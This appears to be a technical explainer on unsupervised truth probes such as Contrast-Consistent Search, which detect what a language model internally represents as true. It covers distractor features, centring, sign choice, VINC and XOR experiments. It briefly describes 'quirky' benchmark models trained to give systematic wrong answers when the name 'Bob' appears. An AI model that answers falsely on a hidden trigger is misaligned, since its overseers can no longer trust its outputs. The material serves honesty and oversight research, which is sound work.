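# Why unsupervised truth probes pick up other features, and how to filter those features out

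## How a probe is trained to answer yes-or-no questions without labels

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that learns to sort statements into true and false from the numbers a language model computes internally, without being told which statements are true. Researchers want such probes because a model's text doesn't reliably reflect the information inside the model. For example, a model that imitates human writing may repeat a common misconception even when its internal computation separates the misconception from the facts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method most later work starts from. CCS does well on many standard datasets. Its typical failure is to divide the texts by some other feature, such as a stray word or the opinion of a character in the prompt.

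### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers usually use the last token's activation because it can carry information about the whole text. In "Are cats mammals? Yes", the last token is "Yes", and its activation can carry the information that the topic is animals, that the answer is affirmative, and perhaps that the answer is correct.

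A linear probe looks for one such piece of information. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool as a way to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. The probe is deliberately simple, so if it can tell two kinds of text apart, the model had already made them easy to distinguish.

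The ordinary way to find the weights is to collect questions, have people mark the right answers, and fit the probe to those marks.

### Why do without labels

People make mistakes when they label data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten datasets for wrong labels, including the IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews that Burns and colleagues also draw on. Questions written by experts contain errors too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. In one set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists corrected the question or the reference answer in 29 cases and removed one more problem. Under the same grading procedure, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. A probe fitted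 to the original answer key would also have learned from its errors.

Reliable labels are also hard to get for tasks that models do better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested human annotators and a model on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, asking which was the man's. The annotators got 60% right. The model reached 80% using labels it had generated itself, the same as with the true labels, and did much worse when prompted with the human labels. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, and is not a probe. The researchers could score the results because the bloggers had recorded their own gender, but a hard research question may have no answer key.

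Training on human approval can also produce models whose false claims people rate highly, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### Contrast pairs

CCS works without labels by using the logical fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. For each question, the researcher writes two texts, called a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't have to label which is which. The answer words can vary with the task. For film reviews, for example, the pair ends in "positive" and "negative".

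The two texts share their topic and almost all of their wording, so their activations encode mostly the same information. Burns and colleagues name the final word and the truth of the text as two differences that should stand out. Either could be what this literature calls a salient feature, meaning one along whose direction the activations vary a lot. To remove the effect of the final word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text before training, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is called centring by answer.

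### The CCS loss

Write p(Yes) for the probability the probe gives that "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, and p(No) for the probability it gives that "Are cats mammals? No" is true. Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each pair the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency term = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence term = [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

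The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text makes this term zero but separates nothing. The confidence term rules out that probe because the term is small only when at least one text in the pair gets a probability near 0. On its own, the confidence term would allow a probe that outputs 0 for every text and so calls both answers false. The consistency term rules out this second probe because the term then equals 1, its maximum.

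| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The top row is a good pair. In the second row the probe rates both answers as probably true, which is incoherent, and the loss is about sixty times as high.

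After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). These can differ, so the prediction is their average, which is (0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925 for the good pair, a firm "Yes", and (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55 for the incoherent pair, barely a "Yes".

The probe in the bottom row classifies cats as non-mammals, but it has the same loss as the one in the top row, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues settled this by scoring the predictions under both readings and keeping the better score. This requires the correct answers, and it means that reported accuracy on a test set can't fall below 50%. They also sketched a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where the probe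 puts this combined statement is the false side.

The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, which pulls the outputs downwards. For example, a probe forced to give the same output for every text does best at 0.4. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this with a symmetric version that treats closeness to 0 and to 1 alike, and later work has used it too.

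To test which term accounts for the accuracy of CCS, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term at a time. They used five datasets on which full CCS averages between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone, and from 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. Because the consistency-only probes could have collapsed into the useless answer of 0.5, Schouten and Bloem also trained them with the length of the weight vector fixed and the directions in which the data do not vary removed, which blocks both routes to that answer. Accuracy was still only 58–74%.

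Their explanation is that a probe with weights of a fixed length can output probabilities near 0 or 1 only if it points in a direction along which the activations are widely spread. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe towards salient features, whatever they are. On the IMDB reviews, probes trained with that term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions.

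### Simpler probes, a ceiling and a floor

If salience matters that much, one could look for the salient direction outright. The PCA probe does so. For each question it takes the centred "Yes" activation minus the centred "No" activation, then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, and splits the questions at zero along that direction. Burns and colleagues call this CRC-TPC. It has no explicit loss for consistency or confidence, but a version of both is built into it. Let a and b be the positions of the "Yes" text and the "No" text along some direction. The variance of their difference is

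Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The first two terms are large when the texts are far apart along the direction, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when a and b move in opposite ways from question to question, which resembles consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested k-means, a general-purpose clustering method that places two centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearer one. Like CCS and PCA, it produces two groups without determining which is "true".

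Two reference values help interpret the scores. The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations. For this probe, Burns and colleagues used logistic regression on the two activations of each pair. A low ceiling would mean that a linear probe cannot extract the answers from those activations, with or without labels. The random-probe baseline, which Farquhar and colleagues use as a floor, is the accuracy of an untrained probe with random weights.

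### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models that are now old and small. Their ten datasets covered sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and phrased each example in about nine ways. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest.

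The researchers compared the probe with zero-shot answers, which are the answers the model assigns higher probability when given the question. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated the zero-shot answers by shifting the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. This raised mean accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

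| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, zero-shot answers reached 90.5% accuracy and CCS only 77.6%.

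CCS beat the model's own answers by four points on average, which was surprising for a method that uses no labels. Well over half of that margin came from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the model's own answers. CCS was also steadier, with accuracy that varied about half as much from one phrasing to another. It still fell 12.5 points short of the supervised ceiling, which means it missed much of the information a linear probe could have used.

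Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by placing a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give wrong answers even where its activations still encode the right ones. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

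This is weaker evidence about lying than it looks, because Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The odd prompt may have disrupted the model's answers without leading it to imitate false ones. The result also depends on where one reads the activations. The 83.8% comes from the encoder, the half of UnifiedQA that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of the model's answers. The test does show that activations can stay informative when a strange context makes the output less accurate.

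Later replications have had mixed results. On Schouten and Bloem's nine datasets, CCS was near perfect on simple factual statements but averaged only 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. On some datasets, its results varied widely with the random starting weights. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually labels questions better than chance when the context is empty. After a long conversation, it usually does worse than chance on questions about that conversation and is not consistently reliable even on general factual questions.

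Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a consistency structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", so a search for that structure should lead to truth. They trained a probe only on Amazon reviews, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", and it averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. This supports their argument, because a direction that encoded only the sentiment of a review should not carry over to questions about physics or news topics.

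The PCA probe suggests a different explanation. It scored within about one point of CCS without using the CCS loss, as would be expected if the accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and truth happened to be the most salient difference left after centring. The two explanations predict nearly the same scores on the ten datasets from 2022. Their predictions differ only on data where some other feature is at least as salient as truth.

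## The answer word: separating "Yes" from "No" instead of true from false

Every contrast pair contains a feature of this kind, because its two texts end in different words. Answer polarity, meaning whether the appended answer is "Yes" or "No", is therefore the first distractor to deal with. (A distractor is a feature other than the intended one that a probe may learn instead.)

A probe that detects only the answer word gets a perfect CCS loss. It gives every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, so the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. But it labels "Yes" as the correct answer to every question, so it is useless for telling true from false.

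*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how far activations shift between the answer words "Yes" and "No" on Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple true and false statements. The median shift was 1.7 times the variation between statements, and in one model it was 4.2 times that variation. Probes that detected only the answer word reached a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth.

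This difference undermines a common way of choosing probes. The result of CCS depends on its random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They had already removed the average effect of the answer word, but on raw activations the same rule would select the useless probe. The 2026 paper recommends ranking the runs by "belief spread" instead. A probe that answers "Yes" to everything has no spread, so this ranking filters it out. Without this filter, one test gave an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.98, depending on how the data were split. AUROC is the probability that a random true example scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

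A probe's confidence can be misleading even after researchers have dealt with the answer word. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained CCS on UnifiedQA with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The probe was confident but only 52.3% accurate on the encoder's activations, while on the decoder's activations it was 97.8% accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5.

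### Subtracting the average "Yes" and the average "No"

Centring by answer is the standard remedy. To see how it works, suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 4 if the answer word is "Yes" and −4 if it is "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. The right answer is "Yes" for two of the four questions below and "No" for the other two.

| Text | True? | Before centring | After centring |
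|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | true | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | false | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 7 a prime number? Yes | true | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is 7 a prime number? No | false | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are sharks mammals? Yes | false | (4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are sharks mammals? No | true | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is 9 a prime number? Yes | false | (4, −1) | (0, −1) |
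| Is 9 a prime number? No | true | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) |

The average of the four "Yes" activations is (4, 0), because the second numbers of the two true texts and the two false texts cancel out. The average of the four "No" activations is (−4, 0). Subtracting each average from its own group sets the first number to zero everywhere and leaves the second unchanged. The two texts in a pair, which were 8 apart in the answer word and 2 apart in truth before centring, then differ only in truth.

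Centring matters even for a probe that already points mostly towards truth. Fry and colleagues show that the CCS prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations of a pair. The prediction is "Yes" when the "Yes" text lies further along the probe's direction than the "No" text. Before centring, a probe with a weight of 1 on the answer word and 3 on truth gives 8 + 6 = 14 for the cat question, where the difference is (8, 2), and 8 − 6 = 2 for the shark question, where it is (8, −2). Both results are positive, so the probe predicts "Yes" for both questions. Centring removes the 8 from each result, leaving 6 and −6, which give the correct answers.

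The PCA probe already includes this step, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average from the data. The average difference between "Yes" and "No" activations equals the difference between their averages.

Researchers usually rescale each group as well. Burns and colleagues divide by a multiple of the activations' average length, while Farquhar and colleagues and Fry and colleagues divide by the standard deviation. Burns and colleagues consider rescaling less essential than subtracting the averages. They also centre each phrasing of a question separately. When they move a probe to a new dataset, they centre the new activations with that dataset's own averages, so their transfer results rely on a batch of texts from the new task, though not on labels.

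Centring subtracts the same amount from every "Yes" text, so it removes only the word's average effect. If "Yes" moved the first number to 5 for two of the questions and to 3 for the other two, centring would leave 1 and −1, as large as the truth signal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that centring only partly removes the answer word. Its effect can vary like this when another word in the text changes how the model encodes the answer.

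### When most of the right answers are "Yes"

Centring worked in the example because the truth signal cancelled out in the averages. If "Yes" were the right answer to all four questions, every "Yes" activation would be (4, 1), so subtracting their average would leave (0, 0). The "No" activations would also become (0, 0). Centring would remove the truth signal along with the answer word, because the two always match in these data.

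A less extreme imbalance removes part of the signal. If q is the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes", the centred difference in the truth number is 4(1 − q) for those questions and −4q for the others. Its variance is 16q(1 − q).

| Share with right answer "Yes" | Difference when "Yes" is right | Difference when "No" is right | Variance, relative to balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 100% |
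| 75% | 1 | −3 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0% |

Imbalance moves the more common answer close to zero, where a little noise can push it to the wrong side. It also makes truth less salient. At a 90/10 split, a distractor with only half the variance that truth has in balanced data would be more salient than truth.

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, so their results provide little evidence about this problem. Balancing existing questions also takes labels, which the method is supposed to do without. When a task offers two candidate answers and exactly one is right, the researcher can avoid using labels by putting the candidates in random order and asking whether the first is better, which makes "Yes" right about half the time. This doesn't work for a single solution to a maths problem, because there is no second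 candidate to compare it with, and someone looking for rare errors will have mostly correct examples, so the answers will be unbalanced.

Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, to test the effect of imbalance. Each text contained a problem and a candidate solution written by a language model, followed by "I think this claim is" and a positive or negative answer word. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and used AUROC to measure how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set.

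The CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as the calculation above predicts. They did as well or better when trained on only incorrect solutions, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The calculation predicts a drop here too, since q(1 − q) is zero in both cases. If all solutions are wrong, every text with the positive word is false and every text with the negative word is true, so centring should remove truth just as thoroughly.

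One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that wrong solutions differ in how wrong they look. One might contain an absurd step and another a small slip in the last line. Suppose the truth numbers of four wrong "Yes" texts are −0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.8 instead of −1 each. Their average is −1, and centring leaves 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. The texts still vary along the truth direction, so a probe could find it. Correct solutions may be more alike. If so, the result depends on the task and may not hold on others.

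The good result also concerns only how well the probe ranks solutions, which is all that AUROC measures. After centring, the differences in the training set average zero, so a probe that splits them at zero has to label some solutions correct even if none are.

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest that future work could get rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, and resample the training set until those labels are balanced. They warn that other salient features could interfere with this too. For instance, if the rough labels follow a character's opinion, resampling would balance the opinions but leave the imbalance between true and false examples unchanged.

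### Which end of the direction means "true"

The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the orientation, or sign, that scored better. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for training these probes, uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the probe. Researchers usually fit both numbers to labelled examples.

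Choosing between a probe's two signs takes one bit of information from the labels. This makes little difference if the probe is guessing at random. On 400 balanced questions, keeping the better sign would raise such a probe's expected accuracy from 50% to about 52%.

For real activations, the bit raises accuracy much more. Fry and colleagues scored probes with random weights on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The random probes averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels. Without the choice of sign, random probes would average 50%, because each direction is as likely to be drawn as its reverse, which gives the opposite answers. The extra 14 points arise because many directions in the activations are weakly related to truth, and choosing the sign turns accuracies below 50% into accuracies above it. CCS therefore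 scored 21 points above 50% in this test, but 7 points above the random probes.

A few questions with known answers can settle the sign. If a probe with the correct sign is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five such questions has a 94% chance of picking that sign. For a probe that is right 60% of the time, the chance is 68%. Both figures assume that the probe behaves the same way on questions with known answers as on the rest. This assumption may fail if the probe has learned a distractor that correlates with truth on easy questions.

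To avoid labels, Burns and colleagues proposed joining statements with "and". If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Sharks are mammals" on opposite sides, the joined statement is false, so the side it lands on is the false side. Joining them with "or" makes a true statement, which should land on the other side. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

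The proposal requires a probe trained on single statements to also work on joined ones. *CCS on compound sentences*, an online post, tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each joined statement combined two candidate answers to the same question. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of CCS probes trained on single answers.

| Test statements | Llama 2 70B: CCS | Llama 2 70B: random probe | Llama 3 70B: CCS | Llama 3 70B: random probe |
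|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| "A and B" | 74.8 | 58.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| "A or B" | 63.8 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 55.1 |

The probes transferred to "and" statements with almost no loss of accuracy but did poorly on "or" statements. The post suggests this is because "or" is ambiguous, since "A or B" can include or exclude the case where both are true. Probes trained with labels on the "or" statements reached about 97% accuracy, so the information was in the activations. From these results, "and" statements look safer for determining the sign.

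The conjunction method works only if a probe's "true" end stays the same between single and joined statements, and the table doesn't show whether it does. Random probes average well above 50% in every row, which implies that the scoring picks whichever sign gives the higher accuracy. If the CCS probes were scored the same way, a probe whose "true" end flipped would still have scored well.

### VINC and VINC-S: erasing the answer word and the phrasing

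In spring 2023, a team from EleutherAI (a research group that works on open language models) and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust. They started from the PCA probe and added another property that truth should have, which is that rephrasing a statement doesn't change its truth value. The method is called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance, and a version called VINC-S adds supervision.

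For each statement and its negation, the researcher writes several paraphrases and computes their activations. VINC-S then looks for the direction with the highest value of

α × variance + γ × negative covariance − β × spread among paraphrases + σ × separation of labelled examples

The variance and negative covariance terms make up the PCA probe's objective, here computed on the average activation over the paraphrases. With equal weights on these two terms and none on the others, the method reduces to a form of the PCA probe. The third term penalises directions that give paraphrases of the same statement different scores. The last term uses whatever labels are available to reward distance between the average true example and the average false one. Standard matrix methods find the best direction exactly, so VINC-S doesn't need random starting weights as CCS does. The objective doesn't determine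 the direction's sign, so the team chose it by AUROC on labelled examples.

The team used LEACE to erase both the answer polarity and the identity of the paraphrase. LEACE edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen piece of information from them. Erasing this information goes further than centring by answer, which leaves any uneven effects of the word in place. It doesn't help with imbalanced data, because if every right answer is "Yes", erasing the answer word also erases truth.

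EleutherAI tested the probes on a benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark contains 12 tasks and models trained to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt but make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where a probe does well only if it tracks truth independently of the model's output.

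| Method | AUROC, averaged over all layers |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Labelled examples only (difference between the averages) | 0.630 |
| PCA probe (variance and negative covariance) | 0.611 |

The gains are small, and the comparison favours VINC-S because the team picked the best settings after trying many combinations. The team calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". But the benchmark may have put the method at a disadvantage, because the probes read activations at the answer word, while the models' special training had covered only the prompt before it.

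The individual terms did not behave as the team had expected. Variance turned out to be important, although they had thought it would be of little use because it has no principled connection to truth. The paraphrase term helped slightly at most. The negative covariance term, which expresses the logical relation between a statement and its negation, made results worse on average across all layers, and the best settings left it out. The team would normally probe the earliest layer with nearly full accuracy on familiar data. At that layer, almost any settings that included variance worked about equally well.

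## Random words added to the text: Banana and Shed

Centring by answer removes the average effect of the answer word but not the variation around that average. To test how much this variation can matter, Farquhar and colleagues added a meaningless word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each text. The probes then sorted the questions by that word, even though both texts in each contrast pair had the same word added.

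### The experiment

The questions asked whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative, and the activations came from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. In the ordinary version, each text gave a review and ended by stating that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". In the modified version, the researchers added a full stop followed by "Banana" for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the rest, so the word carried no information about the review.

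The researchers took the last token's activation at layer 30 of 80. In the modified texts, that token belonged to the random word. After centring and rescaling the activations separately for each answer, they ran CCS, the PCA probe and k-means with 50 random seeds each. They reported results for all the seeds, not just the CCS run with the lowest loss. They scored each probe against both the sentiment of the review and the random word.

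| Method | Sentiment, ordinary texts | Sentiment, modified texts | Random word, modified texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | high | about 50% | high |
| k-means | high | about 50% | high |
| CCS | high | about 50% | two groups of seeds, one at 100% |

The CCS seeds differed only in their random starting weights, but a substantial number of them recovered the word perfectly. CCS accuracy on sentiment was also at chance, so most of the remaining seeds had not found sentiment either.

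Chinchilla's activations still encoded the sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the data along the three directions of greatest variance, it separated clearly by random word and less clearly by sentiment. Probes trained with labels also still worked well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers scored those probes on their own training examples.

The outcome depended on the dataset and the model. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on BoolQ, though its accuracy was lower to begin with. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of an encyclopedia text, the right answer was more salient than the random word, so PCA and k-means did well, while CCS found the right answer with some seeds and the random word with others. T5-11B, an older and smaller model, resembled Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions,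 was less affected by the random words, but CCS still found them with some seeds.

### Why the word doesn't cancel out

The PCA probe and k-means use only the difference between the two activations of a pair. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed". If that word changed both activations in the same way, subtracting one from the other would remove its effect, just as it removes the effect of the review's topic.

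To see what happens if it doesn't, describe each text with three numbers that are either 1 or −1. Let s be 1 if the answer word is "positive", w be 1 if the random word is "Banana", and a be 1 if "positive" is the correct answer. Leaving out everything that depends only on the review, which does cancel, the activation is

s·u + w·v + (s·w)·x + (s·a)·k

Here u, v, x and k are vectors. The answer word moves the activation along u and the random word moves it along v. The product s·a is 1 when the answer matches the review and −1 when it doesn't, so k is the truth direction.

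The product s·w is 1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It is an XOR ("exclusive or") feature, which depends only on whether two other yes-or-no features agree or differ.

A model can have an XOR feature without computing XOR as a separate step, because the effect of the answer word can depend on the word that follows it. The terms s·u and (s·w)·x together equal s·(u + w·x), so the answer word moves the activation by u + x when "Banana" follows and by u − x when "Shed" follows. Any such dependence makes x nonzero. The average activations for the four combinations of words can always be written in this form, plus a constant, so the only open question is how long x is.

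The two activations of a pair are

"positive" text: u + w·v + w·x + a·k

"negative" text: −u + w·v − w·x − a·k

If both random words and both right answers are equally common and independent of each other, the terms with w and a average to zero. The average "positive" activation is then u and the average "negative" activation is −u. Centring subtracts these averages, and the difference between the two centred activations is

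2w·x + 2a·k

The vector v cancels out, but x remains, and its sign depends on the random word. The experiment shows that Chinchilla's activations contain such an x. Without it, the differences would carry no information about the word, and the PCA probe could not have predicted the word better than chance.

Suppose x has length 3, k has length 1, and the two are perpendicular. Measured along each direction, the differences are as follows.

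| Random word | Right answer | Difference along x | Difference along k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 6 | 2 |
| Banana | negative | 6 | −2 |
| Shed | positive | −6 | 2 |
| Shed | negative | −6 | −2 |

The variance is 36 along x and 4 along k, so the PCA probe picks x. It puts every "Banana" question on one side and every "Shed" question on the other. Half of the reviews on each side are positive, so its accuracy on sentiment is 50%.

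CCS can use x too. Along x, the two centred activations of a "Banana" pair lie at 3 and −3. A probe with a weight of 1 in this direction converts them to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1 and give a loss of 0.002. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Along v, both texts in a pair lie at the same point and get the same probability, so the loss can't fall below 0.2. CCS can't use the random word directly, but it can use the XOR of the random word and the answer word, which gives the same result for each question as the random word would.

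The probe can also reach a loss near zero along the truth direction k, but only with larger weights. With a weight of 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.07. In this example, stopping training early and keeping the run with the lowest loss would favour the random word.

The example also suggests why CCS seeds can split into groups. Ignoring signs, a probe sorts by the random word if three times its weight along x is larger than its weight along k, and by truth if it is smaller. About 80% of random starting directions sort by the word. At the boundary, half of the pairs get probabilities of 0.5, which gives them a high loss, so training tends to push a probe away from the boundary and towards the feature it sorted by at the start. This fits the DBpedia result, where some seeds found the right answer and others found the word, but it doesn't explain the IMDb seeds that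 found neither.

Truth appears in the difference for the same reason as the random word. It is also an XOR feature, because a text is true when its answer word matches the correct answer. Removing every XOR that involves the answer word would remove truth too. A researcher who knows about the random word can centre the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs separately, which removes x and leaves k. Cluster-Norm is meant to find such groups automatically.

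### Testing XORs of arbitrary features

Sam Marks, who had created the Geometry of Truth statements, doubted that a model would have a direction for something as useless as the XOR of "Banana" and an answer word. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that the team had seen such directions and that neural networks might commonly compute XORs. In January 2024 Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but concluded that Shah was right.

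Marks's doubt came from geometry. If the four combinations of two yes-or-no features are the corners of a square, a straight line can separate one corner from the other three, so a linear probe can detect "both" or "at least one". The XOR requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which no straight line can do. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, which gives 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. A probe that does much better must be using a third direction, outside the plane of the square.

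Marks used about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and the same number of negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks took the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the final full stop, and trained probes with labels on 80% of the statements. On the remaining 20%, the probes detected the speaker, whether the statement was negated, whether it was true, and the XORs of these features.

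The crucial case was the XOR of speaker and negation, which is true when a sentence is either Alice's or negated but not both. The probe classified it with near-perfect accuracy, although a model has no obvious reason to compute it. Other XORs may be useful to a model. For example, the XOR of truth and negation indicates whether the city really is in the named country.

Marks then centred the affirmative and negated statements separately. Probes could no longer detect the negation, but they could still detect its XOR with the speaker and its XOR with truth. In the Banana and Shed experiment, centring by answer likewise removed u and left x.

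Marks got similar results with the names moved to the end of the text, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case Marks checked, some probe detected the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. Another researcher tested a different model on Amazon reviews marked "Alice" or "Bob" and had less success. In preliminary results, probes detected speaker and sentiment with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR, which a probe can reach without a separate XOR direction.

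### Useful computation or by-product

One explanation, suggested by Shah, is that XORs are useful to the model. If the activations contain directions for two features and for their XOR, later layers can use a weighted sum to read off any yes-or-no function of the two features. Shah noted that an XOR with "not" may be what a model needs to process a negated sentence. The difficulty is that 30 features have about a billion combinations, counting XORs of three or more features, and a model can't have a strong separate direction for each. Shah answered that combinations of many features are much less useful, so a model would gain little from developing them.

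XORs may instead be a by-product of other computation. Two features may share components inside the model, so the presence of one slightly changes how the model encodes the other. Any systematic change of this kind creates an XOR direction, as the "Banana" example showed.

There is some theory behind this. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks whose inputs are many yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. They proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, up to a small error. If features take the values 0 and 1, then

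XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2·AND(a, b)

so a probe that can read two features and their AND can also read their XOR. No training is needed.

Marks tested this idea by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect the speaker and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no better than 75%. In a small simulation with random networks, another researcher found that XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Random mixing therefore isn't enough in a network like LLaMA, where the theorem's assumptions about width and sparsity may not hold. Marks leaned towards a different kind of by-product, in which a trained model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and a probe adds them up. Marks was not satisfied with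 this either, because near-perfect accuracy seemed to require a great many such features.

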